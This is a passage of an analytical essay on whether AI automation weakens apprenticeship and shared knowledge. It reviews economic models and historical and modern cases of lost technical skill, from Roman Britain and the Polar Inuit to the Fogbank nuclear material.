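When AI does half of what an expert can do, the firm's profit hardly changes, even though the ratio is below e. So a ratio below e is only a warning that training may stop. Training stops when the profit no longer covers the cost of taking on a novice. If that cost were 200 units, firms would still train in the second case but not in the third. In the last case, AI is just as good at beginners' work, but it makes experts so much more productive that training is more profitable than ever. In Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026), Rayo describes the outcome as a race between the floor and the ceiling.

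The third case also shows a limit of the argument. Training stops there largely because it adds only 20 units a year to what AI produces alone. Over a long career that is worth about 200 units, so a firm loses almost nothing by abandoning training that would cost 200. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* that nobody outside the pair gains or loses in Garicano and Rayo's model. The end of training would be a serious loss to society only if experts did something that the model leaves out, such as teaching the next generation or catching AI's errors.

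Rayo nevertheless worries that if the gap closed across the whole workforce, society would "start losing knowledge". He discusses government grants or loans, and having apprentices repay their employers by accepting lower pay after training, but he would prefer that universities teach general principles so that graduates start above the level of AI. Garicano adds industry-wide schemes in which competitors share the cost, and cites a Singaporean programme that refunds up to 90% of wages during approved training. The university route works only if people can learn enough of the skill outside a job.

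*The Capability Transfer* (2026) proposes "frontier apprenticeship", which a firm can adopt on its own. The firm gives juniors some of the work that AI cannot yet do, and they do it unaided. This lowers the quality of current output, but the firm keeps training new seniors. The approach looks most attractive for firm-specific skills, because a rival that poached the junior would gain little from those skills.

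### How automation can weaken training without removing jobs

In the models so far, the danger is that fewer people get trained. Enrique Ide, an economist at IESE Business School, shows in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2026) that growth can slow even if every beginner keeps a job. He first circulated the paper in 2025 and revised it in June 2026. In his model, people live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. A novice works for one expert and acquires exactly that expert's level of skill. She gives her labour in exchange for the training and cannot borrow to pay for it, because a lender cannot repossess what she has learned.

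Suppose four novices work for an expert whose skill is 10. Automation halves the number she needs, and the other two go to an expert with skill 5, who previously could not attract any staff. All four novices still have jobs, and output rises at once because machines do some tasks better and a second expert is now producing. But the next generation has two experts with skill 10 and two with skill 5, an average of 7.5. Without automation, all four would have had skill 10.

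In this small example the damage lasts only one generation, because the two experts with skill 10 can each take two novices and so train everyone in the following generation. Ide gets a permanent slowdown because he assumes there are always some increasingly rare experts who are far better than the rest and whose methods have not yet spread. Growth comes from copying these experts. If each expert trains n novices, output eventually grows by a factor of n^θ per generation, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when exceptional experts are more common.

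In Ide's illustration, θ is 0.5, machines are twice as productive as novices, and automation reduces the number of novices per expert (n) from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately jumps by 68%, but growth per generation falls from about 30% to just under 10%. After three generations output is about what it would have been without automation, and after four it is 16% lower, though it grows throughout. By the four measures of decline, society advances more slowly than it could have, but it does not produce less than before or forget how to do anything. Growth stops in the model only if each expert needs no more than one novice.

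The best experts replace novices with machines even though the training they offer is valuable, because novices already accept the lowest possible pay to work for them and have no other way to compensate the experts. In making this choice, a top expert therefore ignores part of the future income that the novice would have earned. Whether society loses overall depends on how much weight it gives to later generations.

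Two changes to the model can reverse the result, one of which Ide calls the scale effect. If machines need less supervision than novices, a top expert can run more projects at once. Suppose each of her projects needs two novices instead of four. If she can run three projects in the time that one used to take, she trains six novices and good methods spread faster. If she can run only two, she trains four, as before. The effect is weak when machines are barely better than novices, or when the human part of each project still takes most of her attention.

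New tasks can also reverse the result. Spreadsheets took over clerks' arithmetic but created work for junior analysts, who cleaned data and checked complicated formulas. When new technology leads the best experts to hire more novices, both output and growth rise in the model. Automation does not harm training if the tasks it removes never brought novices into contact with an expert. A mentor with fewer novices may also teach each of them better.

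Ide acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on whether AI is moving beginners to weaker mentors, although early employment studies suggest that some firms are hiring fewer juniors. He relies partly on evidence from other settings, such as Paul Oyer's (2006) finding that economists who finished their doctorates in a weak job market started at lower-ranked institutions and did less productive research for years afterwards. This supports the idea that a first job has lasting effects, but lower-ranked departments may also offer less research time and money, so weaker mentors may not be the cause.

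Ide suggests taxing or limiting some uses of entry-level automation and subsidising junior posts with good mentors. Counting junior jobs would not be enough to judge whether such policies worked, because in his model the harm depends on whom the juniors work for.

### Why the same technology could help or harm

In Ide's model, a given technology has one long-run effect, whereas Afrouzi and colleagues show that cheaper AI could either help or harm the same economy. In their model, workers learn faster when machines leave them more tasks, and those who have learned enough become managers. Managers use AI to create new tasks, some of which go to beginners. AI therefore removes opportunities to learn but also helps managers create new ones.

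If workers can learn a lot on the job, the model can have two long-run outcomes. In one, there is little automation, starting wages are low, people learn quickly, and plenty of skilled managers keep creating work for beginners. In the other, machines do most or all of the beginners' tasks, and people learn little or nothing. Cheaper AI makes the first economy richer and pushes the second towards what Afrouzi and colleagues call a human-capital trap. Profits are about the same in both, so firms have little reason to steer towards the better outcome. A worker cannot bring it about either, because no pay cut she could offer would change how much a firm automates.

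A flat tax on AI would be a poor remedy because it would also discourage managers from using AI to create new work. Afrouzi and colleagues instead propose taxing the profits from automation and subsidising the creation of new tasks at the same rate. Their result depends on managers being human and having learned the trade as junior workers. If AI could create the new tasks by itself, or if firms could train managers another way, the link between beginners' work and future growth would weaken.

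### How shared knowledge could disappear

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, consider knowledge shared by a whole community rather than within a workplace. They separate general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as a particular patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both. People who work to solve their own problems also add a little to what everybody knows. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug might post an explanation that helps thousands of others, but she benefits mainly from getting her own system working again.

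When a programmer investigates a bug in her own system, her explanation can also help others. Economists call this benefit to other people an externality, and people don't consider it when deciding how much effort to make. If AI tells the programmer how to fix the bug, she has less reason to investigate it, and the explanation never appears. She makes a better decision today, but the community gains less general knowledge.

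That stock also needs constant renewal, because the world changes. Let X measure how precisely the community understands general matters, c how much the current generation adds, and s² how much the world changes between generations. Then:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + c) + s²

If s² is 0.1 and each generation adds 5, X settles at 5. If AI reduced that addition to 1 and nothing else changed, X would settle at 2.7. But when people understand the general picture less well, details about their own case are less useful, so they make even less effort to learn, and X can fall further.

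Whether knowledge (X) falls to zero depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. When X is close to zero, the effort needed to keep it steady is proportional to X², and the effort people choose to make is proportional to X^(ε/2), where ε is the percentage by which effort falls when the reward for it falls by 1%. Knowledge therefore keeps shrinking if ε is above 4 and recovers if ε is below 4. For example, if ε is 6, halving X cuts the effort needed to a quarter but the effort people make to an eighth, so knowledge shrinks further. If ε is 2, the effort people make only halves, so it exceeds the effort needed and knowledge recovers.

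Above that line, with moderately accurate AI, a community keeps much of its general knowledge if it starts with plenty and loses it all if it starts with too little. Once AI's accuracy passes a certain threshold, every community ends up in knowledge collapse, the stable state in which shared general knowledge has vanished because people stopped learning. AI's advice about individual cases may still be excellent, but in the model it is worthless without general knowledge. Below the line, knowledge collapse does not occur, though more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge.

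An ε above 4 means that a 10% fall in the reward for learning cuts effort by more than a third, which is a very strong reaction. Acemoglu and colleagues do not measure ε, which is one of the main criticisms in *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026). They suggest that rules such as a minimum number of years in medical school make effort less responsive. If so, collapse is less likely in a licensed profession than on a website that depends on volunteers. They also cite evidence that activity on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell as people turned to AI for help. This supports the first link in the model, from AI to less public sharing, but does not show that programmers collectively know less.

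In this model, knowledge is lost because it goes out of date and nobody replaces it, not because it is forgotten or destroyed. The danger therefore depends on how quickly a field changes. For example, a century of neglect would do less harm to knowledge of human anatomy than to knowledge of computer viruses.

Acemoglu and colleagues derive two kinds of policy. One, which they call garbling, deliberately makes AI's personal advice less accurate. If knowledge has fallen too far, a regulator first blocks the advice completely until people have rebuilt that knowledge, then caps the advice's accuracy at the level that is best in the long run. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* calls garbling politically and competitively infeasible, with some exceptions. A hospital, for example, would have to accept worse advice for today's patients and hope that others did the same.

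The other policy is to pool what people learn more effectively, for instance through well-run public databases. This always improves welfare in the model and raises the accuracy that a community can tolerate before collapse. The gain is modest, however, because once pooling is extensive, each further tenfold improvement raises the tolerable accuracy by only about the same fixed amount.

### The missing older experts

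Everybody in this model lives for one period and has the same motives. The humanities scholar Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities contain older experts whose main work is to preserve and pass on knowledge. She draws on anthropological research into how grandmothers who can no longer have children help their descendants survive. Older experts do not learn in order to solve their own immediate problems, so AI advice would not discourage them from learning as it does novices. If the model included them, they would add to general knowledge even if everybody else stopped, so it could not fall to zero.

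The formula suggests that a few such people could make a large difference. In the example above, each generation contributed 5 and X settled at 5. If only a small group of older experts kept contributing, and they added 0.5, a tenth of the original contribution, X would settle at 2, which is 40% of the original precision.

Acemoglu and colleagues do not appear to have replied formally, but their paper contains a similar case, as Robbins notes. They consider AI that generates some new general knowledge by itself, and find that this steady supply keeps the stock of general knowledge from falling to zero. The stock can still be low, and it still falls as AI's personal advice improves. Adding older experts to the model would presumably have the same effect, making the collapse less severe without removing the underlying problem.

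Comparing experts to grandmothers also has a problem, because people grow old without any special arrangement but become old experts only if somebody trained them when they were young. In the earlier arithmetic, a profession that stops recruiting still has plenty of veterans for 20 years, and they could maintain its knowledge until they retire. Robbins proposes paid positions in which senior practitioners check and correct AI's output. This would make good use of existing experts, but somebody would still have to train their successors.

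### If AI can do the experts' work

Most of these results depend on the assumption that human experts remain necessary. Ide builds this into his model by multiplying a team's output by the skill of its human expert, so a team with no expert produces nothing, however good the machines become at routine tasks. He notes that AI might differ from earlier machines because it can store tacit knowledge and apply it widely. If novices could learn the best expert's methods from an AI system, they would no longer have to compete to work with her, and good methods might spread faster than they ever did through apprenticeship.

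Acemoglu and colleagues assume in their main model that only people create general knowledge. They relax this assumption for fields where a computer can check the answer, such as games and formal mathematics, and cite AI systems that have made discoveries in those fields. According to *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence*, the original assumption is increasingly hard to defend. It remains more plausible where checking is slow or expensive, as when doctors need years to find out whether a treatment works. Even in the relaxed version, AI's discoveries only supplement human learning. If AI could replace human learning entirely, people could stop learning and the community would still have the knowledge it needs.

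Training is most at risk when AI is good enough to replace juniors but not seniors. In Garicano's lecture slides, *AI and the Future of Talent* (2025), this produces highly paid experts and few entry-level jobs. If AI also reaches expert level and works on its own, firms may keep only a tiny group of people for the problems it can't solve. Training would then have collapsed, but most of the demand for trained people would have disappeared too.

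The length of the intermediate situation therefore matters as much as its severity. A person who starts training today becomes an expert in ten years and works until year 40. If AI can do her job by year 10, a fall in recruitment now may never reduce output. But if AI stops improving just short of that point, the shortage occurs as expected and takes at least another decade to correct. Since nobody knows which will happen, a society might reasonably keep training some people as insurance. In the example with 300 experts, recruiting two people a year instead of ten would eventually leave 60, enough to teach a new generation if one were needed.

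## Historical cases of lost technical skill

Keeping a few experts as insurance is worthwhile only if a lost skill would be hard to recover, and history offers some evidence of how hard recovery is. Writers such as Blow also use ancient losses as a warning that societies decline when they forget how to do things. That warning holds only if people lost the skill before they lost the trade, government or demand that had supported it, but in most of the five cases below they lost the skill afterwards.

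### Pottery, buildings and metal in post-Roman Britain

Roman rule in Britain ended around 410. Potters all over the island stopped using the wheel in the early fifth century, and nobody reintroduced it for almost 300 years, as Ward-Perkins (2005) describes in *A Return to Prehistory?*, an extract from his book on the fall of Rome. Archaeologists know this because all the pottery made in Britain during those centuries was shaped by hand. Builders also abandoned mortared stone and brick.

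Ward-Perkins judges that the post-Roman British economy was simpler than the one that existed before the Roman conquest of AD 43. Iron Age Britons had regional pottery industries, silver coins and wine from Gaul. Southern Britain did not reach that level again until about 700, when Ipswich had a wheel-turned pottery industry and trading towns were growing at London and Southampton.

By the early seventh century, Britain had lost the ability it had in Roman times to make decent, cheap goods in bulk, though its best craftsmen kept their skill. The ruler buried at Sutton Hoo in East Anglia in that period had superb gold and garnet jewellery, made in England. The grave also held a plain pottery bottle of a kind that a peasant could have owned in Roman times. By then it was probably a luxury, because it came from abroad and was made on a wheel.

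Ward-Perkins presumes that too few customers remained to support a specialist potter, though he admits that this is "hard to credit". The historian Robin Fleming offers a fuller explanation in *The Material Fall of Roman Britain* (2021; reviewed by Esmonde Cleary in *Plekos*, 2022). The Roman state collected taxes in farm produce and moved the produce around the empire, and some pottery travelled along the same supply lines. Potters also relied on safe roads, small change and town markets. By the late fourth century, a few large centres made much of the pottery, and these centres lost their transport and customers at the same time when the imperial system failed.

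People still wanted pots, so they looked after the ones they had and took intact vessels from old cemeteries, which is why first- and second-century pots turn up on fifth-century sites. When potters started work again, their pots were rare and crude, a result of what Fleming calls the "great de-skilling". The loss of markets and transport came first, but the loss of skill then kept people poorer than they might have been. Some decline in building skill began in the later fourth century, before Roman rule ended. Skill might have failed first in that case, or builders may have had fewer commissions.

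Esmonde Cleary complains that the book takes the political collapse for granted and does not explain why nothing comparable happened along most of the Channel coast and beyond. If the end of Roman rule were enough to cause the loss, people in Gaul should have lost much the same skills.

Archaeologists also disagree about how much metalworkers forgot. Fleming relies on analyses showing that smiths made the few surviving objects of the fifth and sixth centuries overwhelmingly from recycled Roman iron. But Loveluck, Millett and colleagues (2025), in *Aldborough and the metals economy of northern England, c. AD 345–1700*, conclude that "islands" of metalworkers survived. They measured the metal pollution in each layer of a sediment core from an old river channel 500 metres from a Roman town in Yorkshire. Iron pollution fell only slightly in the early to mid fifth century, then rose until the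 middle of the sixth.

These layers are only loosely dated. One radiocarbon date did not fit, and it came from almost exactly the depth that the researchers assign to the early sixth century. For the period before 1100, they therefore trust only trends that last several decades. The core is also compatible with Fleming's view of the fifth century. At iron-smelting sites, arsenic typically rises and falls with iron, and this pattern appears at Aldborough only from the early sixth century. Before then, some of the iron pollution may have come from smiths reworking scrap.

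The loss of Roman goods and crops affected ordinary people as well as the rich. Many fruits, vegetables and herbs that the Romans had introduced disappeared, some for a thousand years, because nobody was tending them. People ate a narrower range of foods and relied more on wild ones. In *The Fall of Rome* (2005), Ward-Perkins criticises historians who describe the end of the empire as a slow and essentially painless transformation, and argues that living standards in the West fell for everyone "from peasants to kings".

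### Writing in Bronze Age Greece

Officials in the palaces of Greece and Crete kept their records in Linear B, a script for an early form of Greek. Most of the palaces burned down or fell around 1200 BCE, and EncycloSearch's *Linear B Script* dates the script's final abandonment to about 1100 BCE. Greeks did not write again until the eighth century BCE, when they adapted the Phoenician alphabet.

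Very few people could write Linear B. In *Comments on Mycenaean Literacy*, Palaima (1987) gives estimates, based on differences in handwriting, of 60 to 100 writers at Knossos, 33 to 45 at Pylos, 14 at Mycenae and 4 at Thebes. The tablets mention many occupations but never that of scribe, the term historians often use for these writers. Palaima thinks they were administrators who learned to write on the job from the managers of their departments.

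The Mycenaeans wrote almost nothing but accounts. Only nine of the 4,806 surviving inscriptions might have had another purpose, and all nine are on cups, bowls and similar vessels. Palaima finds it "perfectly astounding" that no Mycenaean seems ever to have scratched a full inscription on a piece of broken pottery, as later Greeks often did.

Linear B was not especially hard to learn. It had 59 core signs, while the script used on Cyprus had 55 or 56 and survived alongside the Greek alphabet for at least five centuries. Cypriots used their script for epitaphs, contracts, verses and graffiti, which gave many kinds of people a reason to learn it. In mainland Greece, the palaces employed nearly everyone known to have used Linear B, and when the palaces fell there was nobody else to keep it going. *Aegean Bronze Age literacy and its consequences*, a thesis, likewise argues that Mycenaean society,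 rather than the difficulty of the script, restricted writing.

This evidence has a large gap, because clay tablets survive only where a fire baked them, and the Mycenaeans may have written letters or even poems on materials that rotted. If they did, their descendants lost more than a system of bookkeeping. If not, it is hard to identify anyone who became poorer because the script disappeared rather than because the palaces did. Blow cites vanished Bronze Age scripts to show that recovery is difficult, but the Greeks had little reason to recover this one. They eventually got a simpler script, which ordinary people used for names, boasts and jokes.

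### Roman concrete

Builders never forgot most of the technique behind Roman concrete, although people often call it a lost secret. Masons kept burning limestone and making mortar throughout the Middle Ages. Copyists preserved the first-century BCE treatise in which the architect Vitruvius recommended mixing lime with pozzolana, a volcanic ash. In the 1750s, the engineer John Smeaton used Italian pozzolana in the mortar of the Eddystone lighthouse. Builders in western Europe did mostly stop constructing huge concrete vaults and harbours, which needed a state rich enough to pay for them.

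Builders lost at least one detail of the method. *An unfinished Pompeian construction site reveals ancient Roman building technology* (Vaserman, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) describes a site where work stopped when Vesuvius erupted in 79 CE. The workers had left dry piles of raw material beside half-built walls. Chemical tests showed that the workers had mixed quicklime (freshly burnt limestone) with dry volcanic ash before adding water. The water then reacted with the quicklime and heated the mixture.

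Scholars had understood Vitruvius to mean that builders should add water to the lime and let it cool before mixing the concrete. Hot mixing, which skips this step, leaves small lumps of lime in the finished concrete. If a crack lets in water, the lime can dissolve, recrystallise and fill the gap. Earlier researchers had often dismissed these lumps as a sign of careless mixing.

Smithsonian Magazine reports that Admir Masic, who led the work, was reluctant to suggest that Vitruvius had described the process inaccurately. In Archaeology Magazine's *Roman Concrete Ingredients at Pompeii Analyzed*, Masic says instead that builders may have changed their method in the century after Vitruvius wrote. Live Science adds that nobody knows how widely Romans used hot mixing.

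If Vitruvius did leave out the step, his account shows how a written description can differ from what workers did. Readers had the text for two thousand years without learning the method from it. But researchers recovered the method from physical remains, without a living master. That is encouraging for step 5, though they needed modern chemistry and an unusually well-preserved building site.

Losing hot mixing probably did not leave later societies worse off. Modern concrete sets faster, and steel reinforcement lets engineers build things that the Romans could not. Masic told MIT News, "We don't want to completely copy Roman concrete today." He wants to borrow a few ideas from it to make modern concrete last longer.

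### Kayaks and bows among the Polar Inuit

The Inughuit, or Polar Inuit, a small group in north-west Greenland, lost tools they depended on for food. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) gives the best-known account of how this happened. According to the paper, an epidemic in the 1820s killed the older people who knew how to make kayaks, bows and leisters (fishing spears). Custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions, so there were no tools left to copy. The Inughuit went without these tools until about 1862, when Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them the skills again.

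An epidemic in the 1820s may have killed Inughuit with valuable knowledge, but it cannot have caused the loss of kayaks, bows and leisters (fishing spears), which happened earlier. The first European to meet the Inughuit was John Ross, a British naval officer, in 1818. *Introducing the North Water* (Hastrup, Mosbech and Grønnow, 2018) reports that they already had none of these tools by then. *Development of Polar Inughuit Culture in the Smith Sound Region* (LeMoine and Darwent, 2016) also places the loss before 1818.

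*Life around the North Water ecosystem* (Hastrup, Andersen and colleagues, 2018) gives a longer history. The climate cooled from about 1350, and the Inughuit's ancestors gave up hunting bowhead whales in the fifteenth century. They also lost the large boats and the social organisation that went with whaling. Between the sixteenth and eighteenth centuries, the population became isolated and shrank, perhaps almost to nothing. At some point people stopped building kayaks, which need wood, and very little driftwood reached that coast. In *The Morris Bay Kayak*, Walls, Knudsen and Larsen (2016) examined the remains of a local kayak and argue that people used such boats until shortly before the colonial period.

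Isolation and a shortage of wood may explain part of the loss without any forgetting, but not all of it. One of the migrants told the explorer Knud Rasmussen in 1903 that his group had also taught the Inughuit to build snow houses with long entrance tunnels, which keep the heat in. A lack of materials does not explain why the Inughuit needed to be taught this, since they had plenty of snow. Ships had also begun to bring wood after 1818, yet the Inughuit did not go back to building kayaks until the migrants showed them how.

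Henrich's formula suggests why such a small group would struggle to keep a difficult skill. Explorers counted 140 Inughuit in the 1850s and about 100 in the early 1860s. If 30 of them practised a craft with an α/β above roughly 4, the formula predicts that the group would lose that skill. Even the simpler skill in the earlier examples had a ratio of 7. The population may have been even smaller when kayak-building stopped.

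The loss clearly made life harder. Harper explains in *Taissumani, July 10*, a newspaper column on Arctic history, that people without boats had to stay on land in summer and live on food they had stored in spring. Without bows, they could not hunt the caribou around them. Diseases brought by foreigners probably caused part of the fall in population after 1855, but Hastrup and her co-authors suggest that poor tools may also have contributed. Of the five cases, this is the strongest evidence that a loss of skill can itself make a society decline. But the loss didn't affect every skill. The newcomers adopted the local sledge because it was better than theirs.

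Recovery was quick once teachers arrived, but they came largely by luck. Their leader, a shaman called Qillarsuaq, had killed a man on Baffin Island and spent years moving north to escape revenge. Harper thinks Qillarsuaq learned from a British captain, whom he met by chance in 1853, that people lived farther north. He set out with 50 or 60 followers, and at least 24 turned back. About 16 newcomers joined the Inughuit, enough to restore the kayak, the bow and the leister.

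### Navigation in the Pacific

Polynesians settled islands thousands of kilometres apart without navigational instruments. Their navigators memorised where particular stars rose and set, and used the swell, the wind and the flight of birds to judge their position. When Captain Cook reached Tahiti in 1769, the navigator Tupaia could name and place dozens of islands. But voyages between Hawaii and Tahiti had ended centuries earlier, for reasons that remain unclear. By the 1970s, no Hawaiian knew how to make the voyage in the traditional way.

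A few people in Micronesia, far to the west, still had comparable skills. Colonial governments had restricted canoe voyages between islands, and ships with compasses had made them less necessary. Mau Piailug, from the small island of Satawal, was one of the remaining masters. His grandfather had begun training him in early childhood. In 1976 he guided the canoe Hōkūleʻa about 4,000 kilometres from Hawaii to Tahiti without instruments, on a route he had never sailed. The crossing showed that such a voyage was possible, which some scholars had doubted, but it could not show exactly how the ancient Polynesians had done it.

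Nainoa Thompson, a young Hawaiian, then studied with Piailug and spent long hours in a planetarium learning how the stars moved. He navigated Hōkūleʻa to Tahiti and back in 1980. In 2007 Piailug initiated him and four other Hawaiians as master navigators. Nobody knew all of the old Hawaiian method, so Thompson had combined Piailug's teaching with his own observations to develop a new system that serves the same purpose.

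Ships and later aircraft could take travellers farther and more safely, so the loss of this skill did not strand them. Many islanders still felt it as a serious cultural loss, and communities became more dependent on imported vessels and fuel. Piailug agreed to teach outsiders partly because he feared young people at home would not carry on the tradition.

### Whether lost skill causes collapse

In Britain and Greece, it is fairly clear that government and long-distance trade broke down first, specialists then lost their customers or employers, and few people after that had a reason to learn the work. This is evidence against lost technical skill being the original cause of either collapse. Burja's theory of failed succession could still apply if rulers had first lost the skill of running institutions, but evidence about pots and tablets cannot settle whether they had.

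Losing a skill can still prolong a crisis that began for other reasons. People in post-Roman Britain wanted pots that nobody nearby could make well, and the Inughuit went hungry even though there were caribou within reach. In both places, a shock led to a loss of skill, which then made recovery harder. This supports part of step 5, but something else would still have to start the decline.

How long a skill was lost is a poor guide to how hard it is to recover. The potter's wheel was out of use in Britain for 300 years, but it came back at about the same time as coins, towns and trade, which suggests that for much of that period Britons lacked a market that could support specialist potters. People recovered skills much faster when they wanted them and could find a teacher. For example, Thompson sailed to Tahiti only four years after Piailug's voyage.

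These recoveries usually depended on people elsewhere who still had the skill or a substitute for it. Potters on the Continent had kept the wheel, Phoenicians had an alphabet, and Inuit on Baffin Island had kayaks. If every country automated the same work at about the same time, there might be nobody elsewhere to learn from. People can sometimes work from physical remains instead, as they did with Roman concrete, but that took far longer.

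Automation also differs from the ancient collapses because customers still want the product, so companies have the money to keep some experts. But when machines keep producing the goods, people may not notice that the human skill has gone, whereas a fifth-century family could see that it had no pots. Pacific navigation is the closest of the five cases to this situation, because ships kept carrying passengers while the traditional navigators grew old. Losing that skill also did little material harm.

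### Which losses people remember

Five famous cases cannot show how often lost skill leads to decline, because people are more likely to remember a loss that accompanied a disaster. Suppose societies have lost 1,000 skills, 10 of them during a collapse and 990 harmlessly. If historians write about all 10 losses that occurred during a collapse but only 5 of the harmless ones, two-thirds of the known cases will involve collapse, although the true share is 1%. These numbers are invented, but the harmless group is certainly large. Few people can now use a slide rule, send Morse code or set a page of metal type, and hardly anybody is worse off for it.

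Harmful losses can also be missing from the record. A small group that died out after forgetting how to make its boats would leave no descendants to describe the loss, and its wooden tools might rot. The Inughuit are well known partly because they survived long enough for explorers to meet them and for a migrant to describe what he had taught them. A fair test would start with a list of lost skills, chosen without regard to what later happened to the societies that lost them, but nobody could compile a complete list for the distant past.

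### Whether collapse was bad for everyone

The archaeologist Guy Middleton argues in *Understanding Collapse* (2017) that popular accounts often exaggerate what ended. A ruling class might lose power and its palaces might burn while most of the population stayed, kept its language and went on farming. This fits Greece quite well. At Tiryns, people rebuilt and extended the town after the palace fell.

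Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge, goes further and argues that ordinary people often did better without coercive states. As evidence, he notes in *Goliath's Curse* (2025) that people grew taller after the western Roman Empire fell. Kemp is using height, a useful sign of childhood nutrition and health, while Ward-Perkins relies mainly on goods and buildings. Both can be right, since a peasant who paid no taxes might eat more while owning worse pots. Fewer people sharing the land could also explain some of the extra height.

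Kemp does not find this reassuring for the present. Most people in early states could feed themselves, so they could leave or outlive a failed government. In Britain today, only about one worker in a hundred works in farming, and farmers depend on fuel, machinery and fertiliser that other specialists produce. If those supplies stopped, most people would have no older way of life to return to.

Roman Britain gives some support to this argument. Iron Age Britons had their own potteries, but after four centuries of Roman rule a few large producers supplied much of the island. When these producers failed, Britons were left with a simpler economy than their Iron Age ancestors had. *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, a modelling study, similarly concludes that dividing skills among specialised guilds may let a society sustain more of them but makes it more likely to lose some.

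The study suggests that this may help explain the end of the Norse settlement in Greenland, which lasted from 986 until near the end of the fifteenth century. The settlement had at most several thousand people, perhaps too few to sustain all its specialists once contact with other Norse communities declined. The Inuit were less specialised and may have coped better in small groups. This is one possible explanation of a much-disputed case, and groups with few specialists can also lose vital skills, as the Inughuit did.

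Modern societies are more specialised than any of these earlier ones, but they also have far better records and far more specialists, spread across many countries. If a turbine designer retires in one country, engineers elsewhere can usually supply the same knowledge. This protection is weakest for skills practised in only one or two places, as pottery increasingly was in late Roman Britain.

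## Modern industries that lost a capability and had to rebuild it

Even a rich country with good archives can lose a skill that people practise at only one site. Modern cases are better evidence than Roman pottery or Inuit kayaks in one respect, because auditors recorded what the loss cost and how long recovery took. These cases include Stetskov's two American examples, Fogbank and the Stinger missile, and similar trouble among submarine builders in Britain and reactor builders in France. Economists have also tried to measure how fast factories lose know-how.

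### Fogbank

The US government keeps Fogbank's composition secret. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* reports that outside experts think it is an aerogel, an extremely light solid full of gas, and that it sits between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb. The Y-12 plant in Tennessee made it in the 1980s for warheads including the W76, which US submarines carry. In the early 1990s officials saw no need for more, so they ended production and had the plant dismantled.

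In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains US nuclear warheads, began planning to refurbish the W76 warhead and needed a new supply of a material called Fogbank. The fullest public account is *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found that NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made and that almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. The only remaining equipment was a pilot plant for making small test quantities.

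NNSA recognised the danger and made a sensible plan to open a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, use the pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute that was easier to make, but it did none of these things properly. The factory, the first at Y-12 in 30 years, opened about a year late, partly because of a dispute over safety rules. Work at the pilot plant stopped in 2003 for lack of money and resumed only in 2004. NNSA also shelved the substitute, partly because the Navy preferred a material with a record of nuclear tests and partly because NNSA was confident that it could make Fogbank again. NNSA's own review of another refurbishment lists "we did it before so we can do it again" among assumptions that are often wrong.

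In March 2007 the US National Nuclear Security Administration discovered that its final batches of Fogbank, a material used in nuclear warheads, were faulty. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, but their modern purification method removed an impurity that the finished material depended on. The old method had left this impurity in. The original makers had not known it mattered, so they had never recorded or controlled it. The new team worked out how much of it the material needed and began adding it deliberately.

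The original makers did not know the impurity mattered, so this case differs slightly from Polanyi's master, who knows more than he can tell. They had run into similar production failures themselves, so a retired expert might not have solved the problem. Continuous production would have preserved the impurity by accident, but only until somebody changed the cleaning method. NNSA now understands the material better than its inventors did.

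The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) denies that it forgot how to make Fogbank. In answers from August 2009, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency says it "did not lose the recipe" and faced the usual difficulties of starting a complex process from scratch. It accepts that retirements made the work harder. Its denial is hard to reconcile with the Government Accountability Office's account, although the recipe had never included the missing detail.

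In another post, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that bad planning did at least as much damage as the shortage of trained staff. GAO's evidence supports this, since the factory opened a year late and the first refurbished warhead was also a year late, in September 2008. With better planning, NNSA would still have had to relearn the process, but could have done so without delaying the warheads.

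Production succeeded in spring 2008, eight years after the decision to restart it, but for most of that time there was no full-scale factory. The factory opened in about March 2006, and relearning then took roughly two years, as NNSA had originally expected. GAO puts the extra cost at $69 million, made up of $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop the substitute and $24 million to keep an idle assembly plant ready. (Totals of $92 million count the substitute twice.) The $69 million is about 2% of the $3.1 billion that NNSA then expected to spend on the whole W76 programme, but excludes the cost of building the new factory.

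People can sometimes avoid having to rebuild a lost capability, as happened with the B61 bomb, another weapon in the same GAO report. NNSA no longer made a plastic used in the bomb, and spent $11 million on a failed attempt to develop a better one. It then found that the military no longer needed the bomb to work in the conditions that had ruled out reusing the old plastic, so it took enough from decommissioned bombs to finish the job.

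### Building a bomb from someone else's plans

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in the 1990s that nuclear weapon design depends on tacit knowledge, and that a long ban on testing could lead to the accidental "un-invention" of the bomb. *Tacit Knowledge Involvement in the Production of Nuclear Weapons* (Buffett, 2013) summarises their interviews at the Los Alamos laboratory. Several designers called their work an art. They said a newcomer, even one with a background in physics, typically needed five years to become useful and ten to become fully experienced. Computer models predicted how a device would behave, but designers needed judgement to know which parts of a model to trust. The United States stopped testing in 1992, so fewer and fewer people remain who learned this judgement from real explosions.

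MacKenzie and Spinardi cite historical evidence that copying the atomic bomb took longer than inventing it. The Americans needed 23 months to develop their plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists received detailed descriptions and sketches of it in June 1945 but did not test their own until 1949. British scientists, some of whom had worked on the American project, took five years to copy the same design.

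The British had people with first-hand experience and were no faster than the Soviets, which counts against Buffett's view that the Soviets were slow because they had only documents and had to develop the practical skill themselves. Both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium, with much less money than the Americans had, and this probably explains a good deal of why they were slower. For step 5 of the argument about decline, it is at least as important that both succeeded within about five years.

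### The Stinger missile

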